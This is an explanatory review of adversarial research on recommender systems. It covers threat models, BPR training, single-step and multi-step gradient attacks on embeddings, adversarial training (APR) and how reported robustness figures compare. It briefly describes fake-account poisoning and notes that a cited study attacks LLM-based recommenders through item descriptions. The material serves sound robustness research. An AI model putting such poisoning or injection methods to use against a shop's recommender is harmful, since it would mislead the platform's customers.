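# Attack models and threat assumptions in adversarial research on recommender systems

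## What does a threat model for a recommender system specify?

A recommender system is software that picks the items a particular user is most likely to want from a large catalogue. Online shops, video platforms and social networks run such systems, most of which learn from what users have bought, clicked, watched or rated. A place near the top of the list brings sales or attention, so some people have a reason to tamper with the recommendations. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020) trace research on such tampering back to the early 2000s in *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*. The research began with hand-made fake user profiles and later adopted techniques from attacks on image classifiers, which are programs that identify what a picture shows.

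A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. Researchers in this field usually attack a system they trained themselves on public data, and the damage they report depends heavily on these assumptions. An attack that works for someone who can read every model parameter may be useless to someone who can only open an account, so a robustness figure means little without its threat model.

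### Learning from a table of purchases

Suppose a shop has four customers and five products. A 1 marks a purchase, and a blank means only that the customer has not bought the product yet.

| | Tent | Stove | Kettle | Toaster | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Ben | 1 | | | | 1 |
| Chloe | | | 1 | 1 | |
| Dev | | | 1 | | |

A recommender needs a scoring function, which gives every user-item pair a number. As Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, sets out, the system then sorts the catalogue by score and shows the top of the list. Matrix factorisation is the classic way to build the function. It gives every user $u$ a short vector of learned numbers $p_u$ and every item $i$ another one, $q_i$. These vectors are the embeddings, and the score is their dot product:

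$$\hat y_{ui} = p_u^{\top} q_i = \sum_{f=1}^{k} p_{uf}\, q_{if}$$

Suppose $k=2$, and training has produced the vectors (1.0, 0.2) for Ana, (0.9, 0.1) for the stove, (0.6, 0.3) for the lantern and (0.1, 0.9) for the kettle. Ana's score for the stove is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92, and her scores for the lantern and the kettle are 0.66 and 0.28. She already owns the stove, so the shop leaves it out and ranks the lantern above the kettle. The first coordinate has something to do with camping, a link that came from training and was not specified in advance.

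The blanks make training difficult because they mix products Ana dislikes with products she has yet to discover. In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) proposed Bayesian personalised ranking, which assumes only that a user prefers each item she chose to each item she did not. It trains on triples $(u, i, j)$ in which user $u$ chose $i$ and not $j$. Ana's row yields six triples (two purchases times three blanks), and the whole table yields 22. Rendle and colleagues pointed out that a model trained instead to output 1 for every purchase and 0 for every blank would, if flexible enough to fit the data perfectly, score every blank 0, leaving the shop unable to rank those products.

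He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, write the criterion as a loss to minimise:

$$L_{\text{BPR}} = \sum_{(u,i,j)} -\ln \sigma\left(\hat y_{ui} - \hat y_{uj}\right) + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\Theta$ is the set of all embeddings, and the last term discourages very large values. For the triple (Ana, stove, kettle), the difference in scores is 0.92 − 0.28 = 0.64, and the first term is about 0.42. If the two scores were swapped, it would be about 1.06. Training draws triples at random and adjusts the embeddings slightly after each one to reduce the loss.

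The lantern is at a disadvantage in this procedure because it is the preferred item in three triples, all Ben's, and the rejected item in five.

BPR is old but remains a fair running example. In *Revisiting BPR*, Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) found that a carefully tuned BPR model comes close to the best current methods. On a large dataset of listening histories, it beat Mult-VAE, a neural recommender, by 10 per cent on a standard ranking score. They also found that some open-source versions depart from the original design and lose up to half its accuracy, so two studies of attacks on "BPR" may be testing models of quite different accuracy.

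### Scoring a ranked list

To measure accuracy, researchers hide one purchase per user, train the model on the rest, and check where it ranks the hidden item. He et al. hid each user's latest interaction when the data included dates, and a random one otherwise.

The hit ratio, HR@K, is the share of users whose top K recommendations contain the hidden item. If the shop grows to several hundred products and the model ranks four users' hidden items 1st, 3rd, 8th and 40th, three of the four are in the top ten, so HR@10 = 3/4 = 0.75.

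HR@10 gives 1st place and 8th place the same credit. The normalised discounted cumulative gain, nDCG@K, does not. Its general formula, which *Adaptive Long-term Embedding with Denoising and Augmentation for Recommendation* (2025) gives in full, adds up a credit for each relevant item, shrinks the credit with the logarithm of the item's position, and divides by the best total that any ordering could reach. With a single hidden item the best total is 1 and the division drops out. The simpler form in *From Implicit to Explicit feedback* (2021) then applies: a user whose hidden item stands at position $r$ contributes

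$$\frac{\log 2}{\log (r+1)} \ \text{ if } r \le K, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The four users contribute 1, 0.5, about 0.32 and 0, which average to an nDCG@10 of about 0.45. If the second user's item dropped from 3rd to 10th place, HR@10 would stay at 0.75 but nDCG@10 would fall to about 0.40.

Attack studies use the hit ratio for a second purpose, and readers can easily confuse the two. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, count the real users who find the attacker's chosen item among their top 20 and divide by all the real users they evaluated. If 150 of 10,000 customers see the lantern there, its HR@20 is 1.5 per cent. A shop wants the hit ratio for hidden purchases to be high. It does not want an attacker to be able to raise the hit ratio of an item at will. (Robustness studies use further measures too, and they do not all agree on which.)

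### One seller's threat model

Suppose the shop now has a million customers, and the woman who makes the lantern wants more of them to see it. A threat model must specify her goal, her knowledge, her capability, her budget, and the stage at which she attacks. Papers group these differently, and many treat budget as part of capability.

Suppose a seller attacks a shop's recommender so that it recommends her lantern, the target item, to as many people as possible. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, class this as a targeted attack, along with a rival's attempt to keep the lantern out of people's recommendations. An untargeted attacker tries to make the recommendations worse for everybody, without favouring any item. Mao and colleagues narrow the targeted attacker's goal to a chosen group of users, which would suit a lantern seller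 who gains little from reaching people shopping for toasters. *Spattack* (2025), a study of recommenders that train without pooling their users' data, describes targeted attacks as typically more harmful because they may go unnoticed. For example, a lantern that enters everybody's list at place 20 displaces only one product per list, so the shop's accuracy figures barely move.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows. She can see the catalogue, prices and reviews in any browser. Mao and colleagues also give their attacker part of the training data because, they argue, companies such as Amazon have released datasets. Without knowing the real system's design or parameters, the attacker uses this data to train a surrogate model, an imitation of the system on which to test the attack. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) makes the share of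 data the attacker knows an adjustable percentage. *AlignPoison* (2026) studies generative recommenders, which produce the next item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Its attacker sees no real customer's history and no overall popularity statistics, but can send the recommender any history she likes and read the list it returns. Papers label these levels of knowledge white-box (full), grey-box (partial) and black-box (little), but they define the boundaries differently.

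Capability covers the actions an attacker can take. A seller attacking a recommender can open accounts, use them to click and buy, write reviews and reword her own listing, but she cannot edit another customer's history. Studies rarely assume an attacker who can do all of this. *AlignPoison* limits its attacker to interaction histories and rules out changes to item metadata, whereas the attacker in *DrunkAgent* (2025), which concerns recommenders built on large language models, works through the target item's description. A real seller can use both methods at once, and a defence tested against only one of these attackers has not been tested against that combination.

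The budget limits how much the attacker may do. For fake users it is a count: *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* limits both the number of invented profiles and the number of items in each. Mao and colleagues use the ratio $\gamma = U_a/U$, the attacker's accounts divided by the platform's users, and allow at most 0.1 per cent, because sites restrict registrations from one device or internet address and accounts take money and labour to run. For the lantern seller, the limit is 1,000 accounts. On MovieLens 1M, a film-rating dataset with about 6,000 users that much of this research uses, it is six. Mao and colleagues also caution that a low ratio reduces the number of profiles an attacker needs but does not get those profiles past bot or fraud detection, a point that applies well beyond their own paper.

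When the attacker edits something continuous, such as a photograph, the perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed in a stated norm (a rule for measuring the size of a change), so an edit δ must satisfy $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$. An ε cannot be converted into a number of accounts.

Finally, a threat model specifies the stage at which the attack happens. If the seller fills her fake accounts with purchases in March and the shop retrains its model in April, she has carried out a poisoning attack, because her false data have entered the training set and shifted the embeddings. An evasion attack leaves the trained model alone and changes an input when the model is in use. Zhao and colleagues give the example of altering the interaction log that a trained model takes as input. In plain matrix factorisation, an attacker can change almost nothing at this stage, since the only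 inputs are a user ID and an item ID. If the model also takes product photographs, an attacker can evade it by retouching one. Retraining on the retouched photograph would make the attack poisoning as well, so a careful threat model also specifies whether retraining follows the attack.

### Why recommenders are not image classifiers

Much of this vocabulary comes from work on images. In the standard example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda. The attacker uses the single-step method to compute a faint pattern from one gradient of the loss, then adds it to the photograph. The classifier now labels the photograph a gibbon with high confidence, though a person sees no difference.

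The trick relies on pixel values being quantities. If a pixel's brightness rises from 128 to 129, the picture still shows the same panda. A user ID is a label, even though it is written as a number. If Ana is customer 4711 and Ben is customer 4712, adding 0.3 to Ana's ID gives 4711.3, which belongs to no customer. Adding 1 gives Ben's ID, but Ben has bought different things, and adjacent IDs don't imply similar tastes. Inside the model, Ana's ID is a row of zeros with a single 1 in her position, which selects her embedding. Changing the zeros to 0.01 would mix a little of everybody's embedding into hers, but no login can produce that input. He and colleagues make the same point with BPR triples. Swapping one user for another in $(u, i, j)$ may also change the right answer, so the model's new output need not be an error.

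A five-star form accepts 4 or 5 but nothing in between, and a purchase either happened or did not. The smallest possible change is therefore one star or one purchase, which is why budgets for fake users are expressed as counts. Ratings and purchases also have no agreed equivalent of a change too small for the eye to notice, which Deldjoo and colleagues leave as an open problem.

A trained image classifier normally judges each picture by itself, whereas collaborative filtering, which includes matrix factorisation, infers one user's taste from the behaviour of others. Each BPR step on a triple $(u, i, j)$ moves the embedding of item $i$ towards that of user $u$ and moves the embedding of item $j$ away. Suppose the seller opens an account that buys the tent, the stove and the lantern. Training moves the account's embedding towards those of the tent and the stove, which are roughly where Ana's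 already is. It also moves the lantern's embedding towards the account's, so Ana's score for the lantern will tend to rise even though her own data haven't changed. Deldjoo and colleagues note that a prediction based on many users is harder for any one of them to shift, but an attack on one user can spread to that user's neighbours.

The seller needed nobody's permission to influence the training data, because a shop lets anyone open an account and then learns from whatever the account does. The developers of an image classifier, by contrast, usually choose its training pictures. This difference probably helps explain why Zhao and colleagues call poisoning the most widely studied attack on recommenders.

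The attacks in these studies alter one of three things: the recommender's learned parameters, item content, or user profiles. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) perturbs the embeddings of a matrix factorisation model. In *Adversarial Training Towards Robust* (2018), the adversary adds a perturbation to the target item's image. In attacks through user profiles, the attacker creates fake customers, chooses what each of them buys, and waits for the recommender to train on these purchases.

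## How does the single-step gradient attack work, and why is it so common?

The single-step attack makes a small change to the numbers a model depends on, in the direction that increases the model's loss fastest. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once and takes one step of a fixed size. Deldjoo and colleagues credit the method to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, whose version for image classifiers is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Xiangnan He and colleagues applied the idea to recommenders in 2018. They added the perturbation to the embeddings because a small change to a user ID has no meaning.

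### Deriving the step

Let $\theta$ be the numbers the attacker may change, $L$ the loss, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $\theta$, which holds one slope for each number. For a small change $\delta$, a straight-line forecast of the loss is close to the truth:

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^{\top}\delta$$

The attacker cannot affect the first term, so she looks for the $\delta$ that makes $g^{\top}\delta$ as large as her budget allows. Suppose no single number may move by more than ε. The product is a sum, $g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \dots$, and she can maximise each term separately. Where the slope is positive she raises the number by ε, and where it is negative she lowers it by ε:

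$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g)$$

The single-step gradient attack, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves each number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of each slope affects the step, so a number with a steep slope moves as far as one with a nearly flat slope. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead computes the loss for that answer and moves each number in the direction that reduces it.

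Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 0.5), an item she chose has (0.8, 0.4), and an item she did not choose has (0.6, 0.6). The chosen item scores 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 and the other scores 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the model ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 0.1. The BPR loss for this triple is −ln σ(0.1), or about 0.644. Its gradient for the chosen item's vector is −0.475 × (1, 0.5), where 0.475 is 1 − σ(0.1). The gradient for the other item's vector has the opposite sign.

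With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers both coordinates of the chosen item and raises both coordinates of the other.

| | Vector before | Score before | Vector after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen item | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.00 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.85 |
| Other item | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.90 | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.05 |

The ranking has reversed. The linear approximation predicted a new loss of 0.787 and the true value is 0.798, so the approximation works well for a step of this size.

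Each item's score moved by ε times the sum of the absolute values in the user's embedding, here 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The two shifts together come to 0.30, so a pair with a wider margin would have kept its order. Real embeddings have dozens of coordinates, so a tiny change to each one, always in the worst direction, can add up to a large change in the score.

### Scaling by the norm instead of taking the sign

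He and colleagues measure the budget differently. They cap the Euclidean length of the change (its L2 norm), so moving one coordinate uses up allowance that the others could have had. The best use of a fixed length is to go straight up the slope:

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}} = \varepsilon\,\frac{\Gamma}{\lVert \Gamma \rVert_2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{\partial L_{\text{BPR}}(\hat\Theta + \Delta)}{\partial \Delta}$$

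Here $\hat\Theta$ is the current embeddings, held constant while the attacker computes the perturbation Δ. Coordinates with larger gradients now move further. In the example, with ε = 0.1, the two coordinates in each pair move by 0.089 and 0.045, and the scores become 0.89 and 1.01. The order still reverses, but by a smaller margin because the sign step was longer. It moved both coordinates by 0.1, a distance of 0.141 instead of 0.1.

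He and colleagues call their step the "fast gradient method", not the "fast gradient sign method" (FGSM). Later authors mostly dropped the distinction. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* gives the norm-scaled formula under the heading FGSM. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) uses "Fast Gradient Sign Method" for a step with an L2 budget. Deldjoo and colleagues define FGSM with the sign and give a separate name to a variant that uses the gradient's actual values, yet their literature table marks He and colleagues' attack as FGSM.

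Using the name "FGSM" for both the sign step and the norm-scaled step can mislead readers who compare values of ε. He et al. use 64-dimensional embeddings. A sign step changes each of the 64 numbers by ε, so its Euclidean length is √64 = 8 times ε. At ε = 0.5, the sign step moves an embedding a distance of 4, while the norm-scaled step moves it 0.5. Two papers could therefore both report "FGSM at ε = 0.5" for attacks that differ eightfold in length.

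The cap also applies to each user's and each item's vector separately, so an ε of 0.5 lets every vector in the model move by 0.5. This allows a far larger total change than a single cap of 0.5 on the whole table of embeddings would.

### Training against the attack

He and colleagues built a defence from the same step and called it adversarial personalised ranking, or APR. It adds a second copy of the BPR loss, computed after the attack has shifted the embeddings:

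$$\min_{\Theta}\ \Big[\, L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta + \Delta) \Big]$$

The parameter α (λ in the original paper) weights the second term, and α = 0 gives plain BPR. The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation of the current embeddings, while the outer minimisation searches for embeddings that rank well with and without that perturbation. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for matrix factorisation, so the method approximates the solution with a single gradient step.

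The training loop runs as follows.

1. Train the model with ordinary BPR until it has mostly converged, which took 1,000 passes through the data in the experiments. He and colleagues argue that perturbations are useful only once a model has begun to overfit.
2. Draw a triple $(u, i, j)$ at random and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to changes in the three embeddings.
3. Rescale the gradient to length ε for each vector. This gives the perturbation.
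4. Hold the perturbation fixed, and update the original embeddings to reduce the clean loss plus α times the perturbed loss.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the model has converged or its accuracy on validation data starts to fall.

In practice the program processes 512 triples at a time.

In the worked example, this procedure also moves the user's vector from (1, 0.5) to about (0.93, 0.57) at ε = 0.1, and the two scores become 0.86 and 1.01. The update in step 4 then contains two corrections. Each is weighted by 1 minus σ of its margin, so badly ranked triples get stronger corrections. The clean margin of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.475, and the perturbed margin of −0.15 gives 0.536.

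That difference is small because the model had barely learned this triple. For a triple with a margin of 5, the clean weight is 0.007, so ordinary BPR learns almost nothing more from it. If the perturbation cuts the margin to 1, the second weight is 0.27, about forty times as large.

*Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) measured these weights during training on a set of Amazon ratings. The clean weight fell below 0.01 for more than 85 per cent of triples within a few passes. Even 100 passes after the switch from BPR to APR, fewer than 10 per cent of triples had a perturbed weight below 0.1. So APR continues to learn from triples that contribute little to further BPR training.

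The extra learning favours popular items. In the two datasets that Anelli and colleagues used, the most popular fifth of items accounted for 57 and 65 per cent of the interactions. These items are often the preferred item in a triple, while BPR draws the rejected item uniformly from the catalogue. Training therefore raises the scores of popular items often and lowers them relatively rarely. APR makes these changes larger, and Anelli and colleagues found that its recommendations covered less of the catalogue, were less novel and favoured popular items more than those of BPR.

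Chen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why the method can also improve accuracy. A model may reach a low loss at a point where the loss rises steeply in every direction, or in a flat region where nearby settings do about as well. Training against the worst nearby perturbation steers the model towards the flat region, where solutions tend to work better on new data.

### The original results

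He et al. tested the attack on business ratings from Yelp, saved images from Pinterest and location check-ins from Gowalla. They trained a matrix factorisation model with BPR, then added either random or adversarial noise and measured nDCG@100 on the held-out interactions. On Gowalla at ε = 0.4, random noise lowered nDCG by 1.6 per cent, while adversarial noise lowered it by 21.2 per cent.

Geometry explains some of that gap. In 64 dimensions, a random step typically moves a vector only about an eighth as far along the most damaging direction as a step of the same size aimed along it, and half the time it moves the vector in the opposite, harmless direction. The comparison shows that the direction of the noise matters a great deal, but random noise is a weak baseline, and beating it by a wide margin doesn't show that the single-step attack is close to the worst possible.

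At ε = 1 on Gowalla, adversarial noise cut nDCG by 55.4 per cent, while the share of training triples in the right order fell by only 5.1 per cent. Both can be true because Gowalla has 52,400 items. An item that falls behind an extra 5 per cent of the catalogue drops about 2,600 places, and a drop of 100 places is enough to remove any item from a top-100 list.

Later papers quote different numbers for what readers may take to be one result:

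- **1.6 against 21.2 per cent.** This is Gowalla at ε = 0.4. Deldjoo and colleagues quote the pair correctly in their introduction, but further on they attribute it to *Adversarial Training Towards Robust*, which concerns recommenders that use images. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, repeat it without a dataset or an ε.
- **10 against 55 per cent.** *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations* gives this pair for ε = 1. The 55 matches Gowalla. He and colleagues' text has no figure for random noise at that setting, so the 10 may be a reading from their plotted curve.
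- **26.3 per cent.** This is the damage to the BPR model on Gowalla at ε = 0.5. It comes from a separate experiment that compares BPR with APR and has no random noise in it.

Adversarial perturbations thus do about 13 times as much damage as random ones at one budget and between 5 and 6 times as much at another, and neither ratio applies to recommenders in general.

The comparison of BPR with APR covers all three datasets. The figures below are percentage falls in nDCG after the single-step attack.

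| Dataset | Training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | BPR | 26.3 | 53.0 | 78.0 |
| Gowalla | APR | 2.9 | 13.2 | 29.2 |
| Yelp | BPR | 22.1 | 42.7 | 63.8 |
| Yelp | APR | 4.7 | 12.5 | 31.0 |
| Pinterest | BPR | 9.5 | 25.1 | 55.7 |
| Pinterest | APR | 2.6 | 7.2 | 23.4 |

(The 53.0 for Gowalla at ε = 1 differs slightly from the earlier 55.4. He and colleagues gave the BPR model additional training when they compared it with APR, which may be the reason.)

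APR, which trains on this attack at ε = 0.5, clearly reduces the damage from it. The protection weakens as the test budget grows past 0.5, and multi-step attacks weaken it much further.

A measurement in the same paper gives another reason for caution. He and colleagues found that APR makes the embeddings longer, which they explain by noting that a fixed-length perturbation has less relative effect on longer vectors. Suppose every vector in the worked example were three times as long. The scores would be 9.0 and 8.1, and every ranking would be unchanged. A norm-scaled step of 0.1 on both item vectors would change the scores to about 8.66 and 8.44, still in the right order. The model would look more robust at ε = 0.1 even though only the vector lengths had changed.

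He and colleagues acknowledge that scaling alone would be a trivial solution, and they cite the better accuracy as evidence that APR does more than that. But better accuracy doesn't show how much of the smaller fall in nDCG comes from longer vectors. A test with ε set relative to vector length would have helped to separate that effect from the rest.

The accuracy gains were substantial for a change that didn't alter the recommender's design. On Yelp, APR raised nDCG@100 from 0.0420 to 0.0470 and HR@100 from 0.1721 to 0.1881. Across the three datasets and both measures, the average improvement over BPR was 11.2 per cent. An APR model with 32 numbers per embedding beat a BPR model with 64. The gains depended on ε. They were largest when it was around 0.5 and small when it was below 0.1, and accuracy dropped sharply above 1.

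### Counting the attacks

Deldjoo and colleagues' survey gives a rough measure of how much researchers came to rely on this attack. Its table of attack and defence methods lists 17 entries on recommendation accuracy, published between 2018 and 2020. The counts below come from a recount of those entries.

| Attack marked in the table | Entries | Of these, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM only | 11 | 10 |
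| FGSM and at least one other attack | 2 | 2 |
| Carlini–Wagner only | 1 | 0 |
| Other attacks only | 3 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 17 use FGSM, counting the norm-scaled step as a form of it. (The Carlini–Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem to find a small change that produces a chosen error.) The table slightly overstates the reliance on FGSM alone, because the 11 entries in the first row include TAaMR, a study of altered product images for which the survey also mentions a multi-step attack.

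The last column shows that every entry that uses adversarial training also uses FGSM. Of the 17 entries, 13 use FGSM. Ten of those 13 perturb user and item embeddings, as He and colleagues did, and 11 train with the BPR loss.

The survey's 17 entries are not a representative sample of attacks on recommenders, because Deldjoo and colleagues searched for the term "adversarial recommend", followed up references in the papers they found, and gave most attention to leading conferences and journals. Researchers who study fake users may call the subject shilling, poisoning or profile injection and never use the word "adversarial". The survey dates the first machine-optimised fake-user attack on a factorisation recommender to 2016 but leaves that work out of the 17 entries. Only two of the entries involve altering user profiles.

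So the figure of 13 in 17 applies to a line of research that borrowed its methods from image classification. It is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' view that poisoning is the most widely studied attack on recommenders.

### Why one attack spread so far

The single-step attack takes little computation, which matters most during training. APR has to compute a new perturbation at every update, and Chen and colleagues estimate that such training takes about twice as much computation as plain BPR. An attack with ten gradient steps would need ten extra gradient computations per update instead of one. Saving computation is a weaker reason for using only the single-step attack in the final test, because the researcher is then attacking a finished model and can run a longer search.

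APR was also easy to reuse because it works with any recommender whose scores have a gradient, and He and colleagues published their code. By 2021, according to Anelli and colleagues, more than 15 articles had put APR at the core of a new recommendation algorithm, though the list they cite has 15 items, including the original APR paper. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations* reports that He and colleagues designed the perturbation and the defence for matrix factorisation with BPR, and that others then applied them to fashion recommenders, neural networks and models that use context.

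In APR, the formula that generates the perturbation in step 3 of the training loop can also attack the finished model, so researchers who implement the defence already have an attack to test it with. This probably accounts for much of the pairing of defence and attack in the survey's table. Reusing the formula also means that many evaluations measured how well a model withstood the perturbation it had been trained on.

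Many of these researchers may not have been thinking mainly about attackers. He and colleagues present robustness to perturbations mainly as a way to improve recommendations on new data, and call research on fake profiles "orthogonal" to their own. Anelli and colleagues attribute APR's spread to its gains in accuracy as well as robustness. If the goal is a more accurate recommender, the perturbation only has to be useful for training. Whether a stronger one exists matters little, unless readers take the resulting robustness figures as evidence about security.

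*Recent Developments in Recommender Systems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) still opens its examples of attacks with two that it labels FGSM, He and colleagues' perturbation of embeddings and a perturbation of image features. Ge and colleagues list visual recommenders, factorisation machines, deep networks and auto-encoders as other targets of this kind of attack. Chen and colleagues used the single-step attack to analyse APR but proposed to train without it. Their method, SharpCF, compares the model's current state with its earlier states and penalises movement towards steep regions of the loss. They report accuracy 6.82 per cent above APR on average, at about the training speed of plain BPR. A developer who wants only the accuracy may therefore not need to compute an attack.

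None of these works covers 2025 or 2026, so they don't show whether the single-step attack still dominates research on perturbed embeddings. The recent attacks introduced earlier (*AlignPoison*, *DrunkAgent* and *IndirectAD*) all assume an attacker who cannot modify the embeddings directly, but three papers are too few to establish a trend.

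## How much more damage do multi-step attacks do?

A multi-step attack replaces one large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient before each. In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues applied two such attacks from image classification to recommender embeddings. On a music dataset, a matrix factorisation model lost 40 per cent of its accuracy after a single step and 96 per cent after 25 small steps. The repeated steps probably don't explain the whole gap, because the study's budget also let the multi-step attacks move the embeddings further.

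### The algorithms

The two attacks are the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Both take a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps $L$, and they differ only in where they start.

1. Choose a starting perturbation. BIM starts from zero, so its first gradient is the one that the single-step attack uses. PGD draws the starting values at random from a uniform distribution.
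2. Compute the gradient of the BPR loss at the perturbed embeddings.
3. Rescale the gradient to length α and add it to the perturbed embeddings.
4. Compare every number with its trained value. If it has moved by more than ε, set it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Return to step 2 until the attack has taken $L$ steps.

In symbols, with $\Theta$ for the trained embeddings and $\Theta_l$ for the embeddings after $l$ steps:

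$$\Theta_l = \operatorname{Clip}_{\Theta,\varepsilon}\left\{\Theta_{l-1} + \alpha\,\frac{\Pi_{l-1}}{\lVert \Pi_{l-1}\rVert_2}\right\}, \qquad \Pi_{l-1} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta + \Delta_{l-1})}{\partial \Delta_{l-1}}$$

Here $\Delta_{l-1}$ is the perturbation so far. Suppose one number in a trained embedding is 0.8 and ε is 0.5. The attack may move that number anywhere between 0.3 and 1.3, so if a step takes it to 1.35, the clip returns it to 1.3.

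Clipping is one case of projection, which moves a perturbation that exceeds the budget to the nearest point within it. *Equal Improvability* (2022), a fairness paper that uses the same kind of loop, states that projection is the same as clipping when the budget caps each number separately. If the budget caps the Euclidean length instead, projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε.

An attack with $L$ steps takes $L$ times as much computation as the single-step attack, as Merra (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, points out. (Merra also worked on the 2020 study, and his thesis extends it.)

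### Why repetition helps

For one user and one pair of items, several steps do no more damage than a single step of the same total length, as long as the user's embedding $p_u$ stays fixed. The margin between the two scores is $p_u^{\top}(q_i - q_j)$, which is linear in the item vectors. Moving the chosen item against $p_u$ and the other item along $p_u$ therefore reduces the margin fastest, wherever the items are. The gradient's length changes between steps, but each step is rescaled to a fixed length. Four steps of 0.025 thus end at the same point as one step of 0.1, and no other perturbation of that length does more damage.

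Real items have many users, and their embeddings pull in different directions. The gradient for a chosen item adds them up:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{BPR}}}{\partial q_i} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \left(1-\sigma(m_{uij})\right) p_u$$

The margin of each triple is $m_{uij}$, and the sum is over the triples in which $i$ is the chosen item. As in APR training, a triple with a wide margin has almost no weight until a perturbation narrows it. Its weight then grows, and the best direction for the attack changes.

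Suppose eleven users all chose item $i$ over item $j$, and the attacker may move only item $i$'s vector, by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. One user has the embedding (4, 0) and a margin of 0.1. The other ten have the embedding (0, 4) and margins of 3. The first user gets a weight of 0.475, and the other ten get 0.047 each, or about 0.47 in total. The two components of the first gradient are therefore about equal in size.

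| Attack | Distance moved | Margin of the one user | Margin of each of the ten | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0 of 11 |
| One step of 1 | 1.00 | −2.73 | 0.17 | 1 of 11 |
| Four steps of 0.25 | 0.98 | −1.79 | −0.42 | 11 of 11 |

The single step pushes the one user's margin far below zero, the point where the ranking reverses, and stops just short of reversing the rankings of the other ten. With four steps, the ten users' weights rise after the first step and the attack shifts towards them. The improvement comes entirely from recomputing the gradient, since the four-step attack moves the item slightly less than the single step does.

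The best direction also changes if the attack perturbs users and items together. Let $\delta_u$, $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ be the changes to the three vectors. The new margin contains the product $\delta_u^{\top}(\delta_i - \delta_j)$, which has zero gradient at the starting point and so doesn't affect the first step's direction. In the earlier example with the user vector (1, 0.5), a single step of 0.1 on all three vectors lowers the margin from 0.1 to −0.146. Recomputing the directions until they stop changing lowers it to −0.153. The gain is small here, but the product matters more when the perturbation is large compared with the embeddings.

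### The experiment of 2020

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues used MovieLens 1M and a sample of the LastFM listening data. MovieLens 1M has about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, and the LastFM sample has 935,875 records covering 2,847 users and 33,164 items. They counted every recorded interaction as a positive. For testing, they hid each user's latest interaction on MovieLens and a random one on LastFM. They measured accuracy by the quality of the top-ten list.

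On each dataset, they used BPR to train a matrix factorisation model with 64 numbers per embedding for 2,000 passes. For the defended model, they started from the BPR embeddings after 1,000 passes and trained for another 1,000 with APR, which trains on single-step perturbations. They set ε to 0.5 for all attacks and used a step size of ε/4, or 0.125, for BIM and PGD.

On LastFM, the single-step attack (FGSM in the table below) lowered the BPR model's nDCG@10 from 0.2033 to 0.1216. The multi-step attack, PGD, lowered it to 0.0080 after 25 steps, 0.0060 after 40 and 0.0051 after 50. The APR model's nDCG@10 fell from 0.2421 to 0.2147 under the single-step attack, and to 0.1448 after 20 steps of PGD, 0.1154 after 30 and 0.1106 after 50.

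The next table converts the study's figures to percentage falls in nDCG@10. The BIM and PGD columns are averages over different numbers of steps, so they include the weaker early steps.

| Dataset | Training | nDCG@10 before | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | BPR | 0.2033 | 40.2 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| LastFM | APR | 0.2421 | 11.3 | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| MovieLens 1M | BPR | 0.0447 | 17.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
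| MovieLens 1M | APR | 0.0462 | 9.3 | 50.6 | 50.0 |

APR still helps against multi-step attacks, but how much depends heavily on the dataset. On LastFM, average nDCG under these attacks is about 0.10 with APR and 0.01 without it. On MovieLens, it is about 0.023 with APR and 0.017 without it. Testing only the single-step attack would overstate APR's protection on LastFM, where the defended model loses about a tenth of its accuracy to that attack but more than half to the multi-step attacks.

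BIM and PGD do almost equal damage. PGD is slightly stronger against both BPR models and BIM is slightly stronger against both APR models, but the differences are too small to conclude much from. In image classification, PGD's random start had made it the stronger attack. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues suggest that BPR is less sensitive to the starting point because its gradients depend on differences between pairs of items, but they did not test this explanation.

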